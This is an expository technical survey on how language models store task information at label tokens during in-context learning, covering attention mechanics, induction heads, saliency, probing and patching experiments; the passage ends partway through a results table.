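# Label tokens as places where language models store task information during in-context learning

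## Demonstrations, label tokens and what it means to store information

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a prompt might contain a few reviews, each followed by the correct label, "positive" or "negative", and then a new review. The model usually continues the text with one of the two labels. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, try to explain how the model gets from the examples to its answer. In an influential paper, *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) argued that the model collects information about each example at its label and draws on it there when it answers.

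A small prompt makes the proposal concrete. It follows the format that Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used with three models of three to four billion parameters:

```
The bread cooled on the rack -> foo
A slow and tender film -> bar
Two hours of pure delight -> bar
She stirred honey into the tea -> foo
The rice simmered under a lid ->
```

The right continuation is "foo", because the sentences about food are labelled "foo" and the film reviews "bar". The model did not learn in training that "foo" goes with food, so it has to get the connection from the prompt. It often fails when there are few examples. Gao and Gao report that the model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six.

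Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, an input text followed by its label. The last line is the query, the new text that the model must label. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The label tokens here are "foo" and "bar", which state the answers. The token just before a label, here the arrow, is called the forerunner token, a term from *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024). The paper's standard example is the colon in "Label:". Arrows and line breaks are template tokens, the fixed formatting that every demonstration repeats. In other prompts the template includes words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The model computes its answer from the state at the final arrow.

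### How information moves between positions

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, carries one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the hidden state. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers then read.

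Attention is the only operation in a layer that moves information from one position to another, while the others act on each position separately. If the state at the first "foo" contains anything about bread, an attention head moved it there.

A head computes three vectors from each hidden state $h$ by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query vector $q = W_Q h$, a key $k = W_K h$ and a value $v = W_V h$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt, apart from the name. Every position has one.) The weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$ is

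$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key and $W_O$ is a further learned matrix that converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. The head adds this output to the state at position $t$. Real models also work information about position into the query vectors and keys.

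The exponentials make the weights sensitive to differences between scores. A position whose scaled score is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. The weights must also sum to one, so a head still distributes its full attention when no position is a good match. That attention often goes to the first position of the prompt, which then acts as an attention sink.

A head's query and key vectors determine where it attends, and its value vectors determine what it copies. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) describes these as two separate circuits within one head, the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. A head may attend to a label token such as "foo" because of something in its key but copy something quite different through its value, so a large attention weight on the token doesn't show what the head copied from it.

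The sums in the formula run only over positions up to $t$. This restriction, called causal masking, means that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden states over "bread" are therefore the same whether the line ends in foo or bar, and whatever the query is. It is fair to speak of storage because the model processes the bread line without any information about the rice, so anything useful must be in the demonstrations' states before the model uses it to process the query.

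An attention head can also use only information written in earlier layers. A head in layer 20 reads the output of layer 19, so it cannot use information that reaches a label token in layer 25.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood mechanism for looking something up in a prompt is a pair of attention heads in different layers. Take a sequence [A][B] … [A], where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens. At [B], a previous-token head copies the identity of [A] into the residual stream. At the second [A], an induction head compares its query vector with the keys of earlier positions, matches the information about [A] stored at [B], and copies [B] forward as the prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which trained a tiny model on item-label pairs, explains why this takes two layers. At the start, [B] and the second [A] have no information in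 common, so the induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head has copied [A]'s identity to [B].

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raises the model's score for that token. At least two arrangements of a pair of heads can produce this behavior. In the version above, the first head changes the key at [B], which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls K-composition. The paper also describes an alternative, Q-composition, in which the first head attends from the second [A] to the earlier [A] and retrieves its position. The induction head then uses that position to attend to the token that came next.

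In both cases, the second [A] attends to [B] and the model outputs B. But under Q-composition, no head has written anything about A at [B], and that position supplies only its own identity. Attention to a label token therefore doesn't show whether a head has stored information there.

Literal induction would not solve the foo/bar prompt, because no sentence occurs twice and the same arrow precedes every label. A head that matched on the preceding token would fit all four labels equally well, so the head has to match on what the sentences are about. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models contain looser versions of the circuit, which complete a pattern when the earlier item only resembles the current one. Cho and colleagues describe such a version for labelling tasks. The model encodes each text at its forerunner token, copies that encoding into the label token, and at the final forerunner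 token retrieves the label states whose encoded text resembles the query.

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large ones. They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is broader than labelling from demonstrations.

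### Why the label position, and why perhaps not

In the first line of the prompt, the arrow can attend to the whole sentence about bread but not to "foo", which comes after it. The label position is the first where a head can attend to both the sentence and "foo". If an early head writes "food" into the state there, a later head at the final arrow can match on "food" and retrieve "foo" in a single step.

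But the line break after "foo" can attend to both as well, and so can every token in the lines below. Causal masking determines the earliest position where the model can store the information, but not where it actually does so. Cho and colleagues found that the heads that copy from a forerunner token into a label also attend strongly to preceding tokens of other kinds, and they interpret the copying as a general behaviour from pretraining. If so, we should expect the line break to pick up something from "foo" in much the same way. Later positions are even better for some purposes, such as summarising all four lines. The model can't do that at the first "foo", because it has seen only one demonstration by then and has never seen "bar".

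A position can also have access to information without storing it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave the model Qwen3-8B prompts that mentioned a name and then asked for it. When they stopped the tokens in between from attending to the name, the model gave a different form of it almost half the time, for instance "George" for "Orwell". When they left those tokens' attention intact and blocked only the final position from attending to the name, almost every answer was a wrong name or no name, which suggests that the tokens in between did not hold a copy the model could use. In two of the five prompt formats, these tokens had mainly been steering later attention towards the name, and restoring that attention by hand corrected almost all the answers.

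In one exception, placing "a physicist" after "Einstein" helped the model recover the name more often when the direct route was blocked, although most answers were still wrong. A false profession or the vague "a human" hardly helped. This doesn't necessarily mean that "foo", which has no prior association with bread, would store information poorly as a label, because reproducing a name requires the exact word, while the foo/bar prompt only requires the model to distinguish food from film in each sentence.

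### Five meanings of "task information"

Papers that find task information at label tokens do not all mean the same thing by it. In the example prompt it could be any of these:

1. The label set: the possible answers are foo and bar. Picking this up is part of what the literature calls task recognition, as opposed to task learning, which is working out which input goes with which label.
2. The label's identity: this token is "foo". The token's own encoding puts this fact at the position before any layer has run, so finding it there is no discovery.
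3. The class or content of the preceding text: the sentence was about food, or more specifically about bread on a rack. A state could hold the coarse fact without the details.
4. The pairing: food went with foo in this demonstration. Gao and Gao describe the label token as a slot in a memory, with the class of the preceding sentence as its key and the label's identity as its value. Cho and colleagues speak of a joint representation of text and label.
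5. The rule: sort by topic, food to foo and film to bar. This goes beyond any single line, and a model that looks up pairings one by one could answer correctly without ever forming it.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the attention heads which support task recognition attend to the demonstrations' labels, while those which support task learning attend mainly to the query text. Heavy attention to label tokens may therefore give the model only the list of possible answers. Removing a label token also removes the information about which label it was, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the model lost information about the sentence before it.

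### Three tests of a storage claim

To say that a label token stores something is to make at least three claims, and each needs its own test.

For a label token to store task information, its hidden state must contain that information. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model under study. Even perfect accuracy shows only that the information is available.

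For a label token to count as storing information, the model must use that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a similar criterion from Harding, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses the information in it to perform the task. Ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with an average, tests whether the behaviour depends on that component, but does not by itself identify which of the five kinds of information the model used.

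Finally, if the first "foo" stores "food goes with foo", placing its state in another prompt should push the model towards that pairing. Activation patching tests this by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another and observing the output.

A component can pass the tests for presence and use but fail the test for transfer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models on short computations such as adding and subtracting clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on time problems (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability) and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Probes could identify the kind of problem from the outputs of such heads, and restoring the leading head's own output at the prompt positions repaired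 82% of the ablation damage. But when Quirke moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209 nats, less than the 1.338 produced by a control transplant that left the requested operation unchanged. The effect was therefore not specific to addition. Quirke tested heads rather than token positions, and stresses that a transferable state might exist elsewhere in the model. The result is a reason to test transfer separately, but it does not show whether label tokens store transferable task information.

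A transplant can also succeed regardless of what the model has learned. Suppose the example prompt has a twin in which foo and bar are swapped. The model runs on the original prompt, but at every layer the keys and values at the label positions are replaced with those from the twin. The answer flips, and Gao and Gao prove that it must. All other positions start with the same tokens in both prompts, and at each layer they combine their own identical states with the twin's keys and values at the labels, so they compute exactly what they would have computed in the twin. This holds even for a transformer with random weights. A transplant becomes informative when it is partial: when it covers only a few layers, replaces values without keys, or uses keys from a twin in which a sentence changed but the label tokens did not.

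The experiments in the literature match these tests fairly well. Attention measurements address none of the tests directly, though they narrow down where to look. Decoding with probes tests presence, deleting states or blocking attention to them tests use, and transplanting states tests transfer. The transplant experiments include the work on task vectors, which are single hidden states that make a model perform a task without demonstrations. Head-by-head tracing tests use and transfer in individual heads, through ablation and patching. Random or swapped labels help to separate the five meanings, because they break the usual link between a label's identity and the text before it. Researchers can run all three tests on small transformers that they build or train on synthetic tasks, where they control exactly what there is to store.

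## Where attention goes: measurements on label tokens

The claim that label tokens store task information began in 2023, when Wang and colleagues used attention to map which tokens mattered to which while a GPT model judged the sentiment of short texts. In the early layers, the strong links ran from the text to the labels, and in the later layers they ran from the labels to the final position, where the model gives its answer. In the rest of the paper, the researchers try to quantify this impression.

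### Saliency

A raw attention weight is a poor guide to a token's importance, because a head can attend heavily to a token and copy almost nothing from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this in BERT, an older language model. BERT's heads gave large weights to the special tokens that separate passages but copied only short vectors from them, so these tokens contributed little.

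Wang and colleagues therefore used saliency, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss:

$$I_l(t,j) = \Bigl|\sum_h \alpha^{h,l}_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \alpha^{h,l}_{t,j}}\Bigr|$$

Here $\alpha^{h,l}_{t,j}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the label. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −1.5 scores 0.3, while a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.006. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a weight that raises the loss scores as highly as one that lowers it by the same amount.

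From these scores they computed three averages for each layer:

- $S_{wp}$, the flow from text to labels, averages over every pair of a label token and an earlier token.
- $S_{pq}$, the flow from labels to the answer, averages over the links from each label token to the final position.
- $S_{ww}$ averages over all the remaining pairs and serves as a baseline.

They ran GPT2-XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) on four datasets, covering film reviews (SST-2), question types (TREC), news topics (AGNews) and emotions in dialogue (EmoC). Each prompt contained one demonstration per class, and they averaged the results over 1,000 test inputs and five random seeds. $S_{wp}$ was high in the early layers and then declined, while $S_{pq}$ started low and came to dominate. Both usually exceeded the baseline. From this they proposed that the model gathers information at label tokens in shallow layers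 and reads it from them in deep ones. They also tested the proposal on GPT-J (six billion parameters), partly by blocking attention into the labels. Both models are now old and weak, and with these prompts GPT2-XL gave the right label 51.9% of the time on average and GPT-J 56.8%.

Some of the pattern would appear in any transformer. In the last layer, only the output at the final position can affect the answer, so the gradient for every other destination is zero. $S_{wp}$ must therefore end at zero, regardless of what information the labels hold. The baseline also becomes easy to exceed, since only 39 of the 780 pairs in a 40-token prompt lead to the final position. A fairer comparison in the deep layers would compare labels with colons and other tokens as sources for the final position alone. The early layers are more informative, because any pair of tokens can still matter there and the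 links into labels still stood out. But $S_{wp}$ counts links from all earlier tokens, including colons and previous labels, so it doesn't show that the labels were collecting information from the review itself.

### Attention as a classifier

If the model takes its answer from the label tokens, it should usually output the label that gets more attention. To test this, Wang and colleagues summed the attention weights from the final position to each label token across all heads in a layer, and used the totals as scores for the possible answers. They then calculated the AUC-ROC. With two labels, this is the probability that attention to "Positive" is higher for a review the model classified as positive than for one it classified as negative. Guessing gives 0.5. In both models, the AUC-ROC came close to 0.8 in the deep layers.

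The test compares attention with the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. Wang and colleagues repeated it on LLaMA-33B with the arbitrary labels A and B, because the two smaller models did little better than chance with these labels. Given eight demonstrations per class, LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% accuracy on film reviews, and attention in the deep layers again predicted its answers best.

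However, the attention could be a consequence of the answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue, in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that in newer models the hidden state at the final position favours the correct label after only a few layers. A later head may therefore attend to "Positive" because the final position already favours that label. An AUC of 0.8 can't distinguish attention that produces the answer from attention that results from it.

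Wang and colleagues went on to treat attention to the labels as a classifier in its own right. Suppose that the probability of each label is proportional to the attention on its token. Let $t$ be the final position and $p_i$ the position of label $i$, with label $C$ as the reference. The denominator of the softmax is the same for both labels, so it cancels:

$$\log\frac{\alpha_{t,p_i}}{\alpha_{t,p_C}} = (k_{p_i}-k_{p_C})\cdot\frac{q_t}{\sqrt{d}}$$

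This has the form of logistic regression, a classifier that computes the log-odds of a class as a weighted sum of input features. The features here are the entries of the scaled query vector. The weights are the difference between two keys, and they come from the demonstrations in the prompt rather than being set by training, as in ordinary logistic regression.

For example, suppose the scaled query vector is (2, 1), the key at "foo" is (0.9, 0.2) and the key at "bar" is (0.3, 0.4). The scores are 2.0 for "foo" and 1.0 for "bar". "Foo" then gets $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$ times as much attention as "bar", which is 73% against 27% if we count only those two tokens. Attention to other tokens in the prompt doesn't change this ratio.

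The derivation assumes its most important step, that attention to a label's token equals the probability of that label. This can hold only if the head's value vectors turn attention to "foo" into a higher score for "foo", but the equation omits the value vectors.

Ordinary logistic regression also has an intercept, a constant for each class that doesn't depend on the input. Wang and colleagues added one by multiplying the attention on each label by a learned factor $\exp(\beta_i)$. In the example, an intercept of 1.5 for bar would multiply its weight by about 4.5 and change the result to 62% to 38% in favour of bar. They trained a separate intercept for every label, head and layer, using four extra labelled examples per class, and left the rest of GPT2-XL unchanged. For comparison, they also put the extra examples into the prompt as ordinary demonstrations.

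| Accuracy of GPT2-XL (%) | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.3 | 57.6 | 73.3 | 15.4 | 51.9 |
| Five per class (three for AGNews) | 64.8 | 60.4 | 52.5 | 9.8 | 46.9 |
| One per class, with trained intercepts | 90.1 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 41.6 | 68.6 |

Adjusting attention to the labels evidently has a large effect on the answers, but more than four-fifths of the total gain comes from SST-2 and EmoC. On EmoC, the ordinary prompt scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels, so the model probably strongly favored some labels regardless of the input. An intercept is well suited to correcting that kind of bias, and would do so even if the label tokens stored no information beyond the label names.

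The same equation also suggests that the model should confuse labels with nearly the same key, because no query vector of ordinary size can give one much more attention than the other. Wang and colleagues tested this on the six question types in TREC by measuring the distances between label keys along the ten directions in which the query vectors varied most. They compared these distances with how well the model's probabilities separated each pair of classes. Description and Entity had the closest keys, and the model confused them most. Abbreviation also had a key close to each of theirs and was easily confused with both. This is modest support, since there are only 15 pairs and the paper compares them by heatmap, without a correlation coefficient. The keys might also be close because the label words are similar, rather than because the tokens had gathered information from similar questions.

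### Keys as descriptions of the examples

Adding up all the heads in a layer can hide what each one does. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) searched for the individual heads that matter in Llama-7B and GPT-J. They used foo and bar as labels, with two demonstrations of each. In each model they picked out twelve heads, six that made foo more likely and six that made bar more likely.

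Setting the six heads for the correct label to zero cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had not simply lost the ability to choose. Without its "foo" heads, Llama-7B almost never got questions whose answer was "foo" right, while its accuracy on "bar" questions rose from 89.0% to 99.2%. Each set of heads supplies a particular label, so removing one set makes the model favor the other label.

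To see what the heads read, Yu and Ananiadou split each one into its parts. Almost all of the heads' effect on the choice between foo and bar (99.1%) came from the label positions. In a case study with GPT2-large, they gave the model this prompt:

```
love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:
```

They then translated one head's vectors at the labels into the nearest vocabulary words. The values at the "bar" tokens gave words such as "BAR", "Barron" and "Barrett", so they carried the label's name. The keys seemed to describe the example before the label. The key at the "bar" after "love" gave "kisses", "goddess" and "love", and the words for the key at the "foo" after "two" included "three", "two" and "twelve". However, this is only one head on one prompt, and the key at the label after "eight" gave no number words.

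Yu and Ananiadou compare the query and key matrices to the two towers of a retrieval system, which turn a request and a stored item into vectors whose dot product measures their similarity. In a head of this kind, the query matrix encodes the query and the key matrix encodes the demonstration at each label token. The better the two match, the more of that label the head copies. On this account, the stored description of the example determines how much the head reads from a position, and the content it copies is the label's name.

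Yu and Ananiadou's main evidence comes from swapping foo and bar in the demonstrations. After the swap, attention to foo in Llama-7B's foo heads fell by 21.8% and attention to bar rose by 124.8%, while the values showed no consistent trend. They conclude that the shift in attention is the main cause of the changed answer.

The absolute figures support the similarity account less strongly. Before the swap, the foo heads put 0.742 of their attention on the foo positions and 0.047 on the bar positions. Applying the percentage changes to these averages gives about 0.58 on foo and 0.11 on bar after the swap, even though the query now belongs with the bar examples. The heads apparently respond mainly to the token "foo" itself, and similarity only adjusts how much they attend to it.

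Recency could also explain the shift in attention, because the last two demonstrations in all these prompts had the same class as the query. A head that simply attended more to recent labels would also have moved its attention from foo to bar when the labels were swapped.

To examine recency separately, Yu and Ananiadou moved the two matching demonstrations to the front of the prompt. Attention to their labels fell, and attention to the other label rose. They attribute this to positional information, which enters the query and key vectors and raises the scores of later tokens. Position also has an effect in the early layers, where the final position takes in more information from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones. When they removed the effect of position from the selected heads, the standard deviation of accuracy across demonstration orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and by 10.6%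 in GPT-J. They attribute part of the remaining variation to the early layers.

The same approach explains why models favour the most frequent label. A label with more demonstrations has more positions that can receive attention, and because softmax weights sum to one, less attention is left for the other labels. In both models, deleting one foo demonstration lowered the total attention on foo in the foo heads and raised the attention on bar in the bar heads.

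### Finding the labels and choosing between them

Yang and colleagues looked for separate heads for task recognition (finding the possible labels) and task learning (choosing the right one). They scored each head by what it writes at the final position, without looking at where it attends.

To make a prediction, a model takes the dot product of its last hidden state with an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary. A head therefore raises the score of "foo" by writing something that points along the unembedding vector of "foo". Let $a$ be the head's output, $u_y$ the unembedding vector of label $y$, $y^*$ the correct label, and $P$ the projection onto the space spanned by all the labels' unembedding vectors. The two scores are

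$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}.$$

The recognition score, TR, measures how much the head writes in the directions of the labels, regardless of which label is correct. The learning score, TL, measures how far that output favours the correct label over the wrong ones, relative to the output's size. Yang and colleagues summed the scores over prompts for 50 queries in each dataset and selected the top 3% of heads on each score. They studied six models, from Llama3.2-3B to Yi-34B, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt.

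Of the heads selected in this way, recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, and learning heads attended more to the query text. Yang and colleagues also ranked all heads by an induction score, defined as the total attention from the final colon to the label tokens. The top 10% of heads by this score ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning, which is what a random selection would give. Heads that attend to labels therefore tend to promote the label set, but by this measure they are no better than other heads at telling the labels apart.

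Removing the two kinds of head caused different failures. In Llama3-8B, removing the top recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Yang and colleagues also scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left the model no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads did as much damage as before.

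A test with new labels is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual labels with numbers such as 0 and 1, and found that removing the recognition heads had little effect. They take this as a sign that the two functions are independent, since the original label set no longer applied. But if these heads only copied whatever was at the label positions, removing them should have hurt performance with numbers too. In a related test on film reviews, heads selected with "positive" and "negative" still mattered in most models when the labels were changed to "favourable" and "unfavourable". The recognition heads may therefore be partly specific to a family of label words.

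Yang and colleagues also used the heads' outputs to steer models given prompts without demonstrations. They averaged each head's output at the final position over 50 prompts with demonstrations, summed the averages for each group of heads, and added the result halfway through the model. The recognition heads' output raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, and the learning heads' output helped less. In the two Qwen models, which were already better at the tasks without demonstrations, the two outputs worked equally well. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, a language model acting as judge rated the reviews higher with the learning heads' output than with the recognition heads' output. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the task having no fixed list of answers, which makes recognition less useful. Yi-34B was an exception, as steering made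 its reviews worse.

The scores may exaggerate the separation between recognition heads and learning heads, because the learning score, TL, divides by the size of the head's output. Suppose the unembedding vectors of foo and bar are perpendicular and of length one, and foo is correct. Head A adds 3 to foo's score and 2 to bar's. Head B adds 0.5 to foo's score and subtracts 0.5 from bar's. Both widen the gap between the labels by 1, so they contribute equally to the choice. But A has a recognition score of 3.6 and a learning score of 0.28, while B has 0.71 and 1.41. A head that attends to all the labels, but somewhat more to the matching ones, behaves like A, so it would count as a recognition head even though it also helps to choose the label. These results are therefore compatible with the selective reading at label tokens that Yu and Ananiadou describe.

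The learning heads also need a source for the mapping. If they attend mainly to the query text, they may be reading information that earlier heads moved there from the demonstrations, since every query token can attend to all the demonstrations. A map of attention from the final position would miss such a route from the labels to the answer.

### Rival reasons for looking at a label

A head may attend to "foo" just to copy the word, which it can do even if no earlier head has written anything there. Yu and Ananiadou's foo heads strongly favor "foo" even when it is the wrong answer, which fits this explanation.

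Alternatively, the label position may hold a summary of its example, and the head picks out the labels whose summaries match the query. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth: Understanding how Language Models Process False Demonstrations*, measure this selectivity as the attention a head gives to labels that follow examples of the query's class, minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. In a toy task of sorting words into categories, they show one head that attends to labels regardless of class, another that is sensitive to class but doesn't concentrate on labels, and a third that concentrates on labels of the query's class. The first and third could have the same total attention on label tokens. In prompts with deliberately wrong labels, the five most selective heads in GPT-J also promoted the labels they attended to, raising the wrong label's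 score by 6.5 more than the right label's. For random heads, the difference was roughly zero.

Labels could also attract attention because of their position alone. Yu and Ananiadou found that recent labels have an advantage, and an ordinary induction head at the final arrow attends to every label alike, because each one follows an arrow. Induction also occurs outside labelling tasks. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that when a token recurs in a list, several open models give the highest probability to the token that followed it before, and that removing induction heads weakens this tendency. Repeated tokens can also produce an attention pattern that only appears to involve the labels. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) describes a head whose attention pattern recurs with every label, but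 the head was matching identical tokens, and from a colon it attended almost entirely to earlier colons. Removing it still caused a very large drop in accuracy.

In the foo/bar prompt with the bread and the film reviews, suppose a head at the final arrow gives 0.35 of its attention to each "foo" and 0.10 to each "bar". It may prefer the word "foo", or it may be matching the query about rice with the sentences about food. Every foo in the prompt follows a food sentence, so both explanations predict the same weights, and collecting more prompts of this kind won't help. The explanations come apart only when something in a demonstration changes:

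| Why the head attends to a particular "foo" | Replace that "foo" with "bar" | Replace its food sentence with a film review | Move the whole line earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers the word "foo" | Attention falls | No change | No change |
| It matches the class of the example | No change | Attention falls | No change |
| It favours recent labels | No change | No change | Attention falls |
| It follows the repeated arrow | No change | No change | No change |

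In a real model, each of these edits can also change the state at the final position, and therefore the query vector the head uses. Comparing attention before and after the edit would mix the two effects. For a cleaner experiment, Gao and Gao made the edit in a second prompt and transplanted only the keys or only the values from its label token. They found that exchanging the labels changed the answer mainly through the values, while changing a sentence did so through the keys.

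## What can be read out of label-token states

Attention measurements show which tokens heads attend to, but not everything the hidden state at a label contains. Decoding experiments examine the states themselves, but they have to separate information the model has added from the identity of the token. In the foo/bar prompt, for example, every "foo" follows a sentence about food and every "bar" follows one about film, so a classifier that predicts the topic from the label's hidden state could score 100% just by recognising the word.

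Cho and colleagues designed several experiments with this difficulty in mind. They used Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion) on six datasets, three of film reviews and one each of financial news, question types and news topics. Each prompt had four demonstrations, and they sampled 512 test texts per dataset. The results given here are their main ones, for the 80-layer Llama 3 70B.

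### Two ways to read a state

Their first measure, kernel alignment, checks whether two models group the same texts together. A separate model trained to represent sentences, BGE M3, turns each of the 512 texts into a vector, and for each text the researchers list the 64 others with the most similar vectors. They make a second list from the language model's hidden states at a chosen token and layer. For text $i$, the alignment is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

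$$\text{KA}_i = \frac{|N_{\text{BGE}}(i) \cap N_{\text{LM}}(i)|}{64}$$

The final score is the average over all texts. Unrelated lists would agree on about 64/512, or 12.5%. A high score means the hidden states arrange the texts much as a good sentence encoder does.

Label tokens have an advantage on this measure before the language model processes any text. Every "positive" token has the same vector before the first layer, so a positive review's nearest neighbours are other positive reviews. BGE M3 also places positive reviews near one another, so the two lists of neighbours partly agree. Cho and colleagues call this agreement the background value and estimate it for an encoder that separates the classes perfectly. With two equally common labels, the 64 neighbours in each list come from the same 256 texts, so the lists agree on about 25%. With six labels, they would agree on 75%.

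The other measure is a centroid classifier. The researchers average the hidden states of 256 labelled texts by class, then assign each new text to the class with the nearest average. This works only if the classes already form reasonably separate clusters, so its success depends less on what the classifier itself can learn than a large trained network's would.

### From the text to the colon to the label

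The forerunner token, here the colon before the label, encoded the text best. Its alignment with BGE M3 rose over layers 0 to 28 and stayed high through the final layer. The label tokens encoded the text less well, even though they started ahead. The centroid classifier's accuracy at the colon rose in the same way and was 84.27% at layer 34.

Earlier demonstrations improved the model's encoding of a text. Without demonstrations, the model encoded a text worse if its wording was hard to predict, but this relationship disappeared with eight demonstrations. A later label may therefore receive a better encoding of its text than an earlier one.

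The encoding also reflects position. Cho and colleagues placed the same text after different numbers of demonstrations and found that its states at the colon were more similar when those numbers were closer. This was also true when the texts differed. A label near the query may therefore match it partly because of the label's position, which is how they explain the extra influence of recent demonstrations.

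To test whether the encoding reaches the label, researchers replaced the label words with the letters A, B, C and so on. They measured the alignment between the colon's state in one layer and the label's state in the next. The alignment rose gradually, then jumped once the encoding at the colon was complete, which they interpret as copying from the colon to the label.

The gradual part of the rise in agreement between the colons' neighbours and the letters' neighbours is weak evidence that information moves between the two positions. The colons all start with the same vector and slowly form clusters by class. If each letter always stands for one class, the letters are clustered by class from the start. The two sets of neighbours would then come to agree even if no information moved. Switching from words to letters removes the labels' meaning but not this effect.

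As separate evidence, Cho and colleagues counted the attention heads in which a label token puts at least five times as much attention on the preceding colon as it would if its attention were spread evenly. With 100 tokens, that threshold is 5%. The count peaked in the layers where the alignment jumped. It was almost the same when they replaced the labels with wrong ones, so this attention hardly depends on whether the label fits the text.

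The wrong labels also help distinguish information about the text from information about the label word. When "negative" follows a positive review, a classifier predicts "negative" if it uses the label word and "positive" if it uses information about the review. Cho and colleagues trained a centroid classifier on states at the colon and applied it to states at the label, using two datasets of film reviews. In the layers where copying took place, it often identified the review's true class, whether the label was right or wrong. A second classifier, trained on label states, gave extreme results that indicate it was using the label word. The label state therefore holds both the text's class and the label's identity, and a simple classifier can recover either.

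The classifier trained on colons was more accurate at correct labels than at the colons, and less accurate at wrong labels. The researchers suggest this is because the word "positive" has a component along the direction that separates positive reviews from negative ones. For example, if a positive review contributes 1 along that direction and the label word adds or subtracts 0.3, the total is 1.3 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative". The review contributes equally in both cases, but the second state is closer to the boundary and easier to misclassify. They offer this as one reason models tolerate some wrong labels.

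Each layer's classifier was trained on the colon's states in that layer. After layer 35, the classifiers became less accurate at the labels, from which Cho and colleagues infer that the colon and the label stop sharing information. But the classifiers would also fail at the label if the colon came to represent the text differently in later layers and the label's features did not change.

### What this changes in the anchor hypothesis

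Wang and colleagues proposed that label tokens collect information about the text in the shallow layers. Cho and colleagues proposed that the colon collects most of this information and the label receives a copy. The two accounts conflict less than they might seem to, because Wang and colleagues' measure of the links into the labels could not distinguish a direct route from one through the colon. Cho and colleagues argue against a direct route because accuracy fell sharply when they stopped the colons from attending to the demonstrations' texts, even though the labels could still attend to those texts directly.

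The copying is also less specific to labels than the word "anchor" suggests, because the same heads copy from preceding tokens throughout the prompt. Finding text features at a label therefore doesn't show that label positions have a special role in storage.

However, a state with a low alignment score can still be useful for the task. BGE M3 represents many aspects of a sentence, so a state that recorded only "food, labelled foo" would align poorly with it, even though the foo/bar prompt requires nothing more. The tests with wrong labels used only two classes, positive and negative. They show that the label state contains the class of the text, but not whether it also contains details such as the bread or the rack.

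### Readable but unused

In one comparison, a simple classifier did better than the language model whose states it was reading. Cho and colleagues classified the query from its final colon, using either the model's own output layer or the centroid classifier, at layer 34 and at the end of the model:

| State at the query's colon | Model's own output layer | Centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 34 | 49.29% | 84.27% |
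| Final layer | 66.19% | 83.24% |

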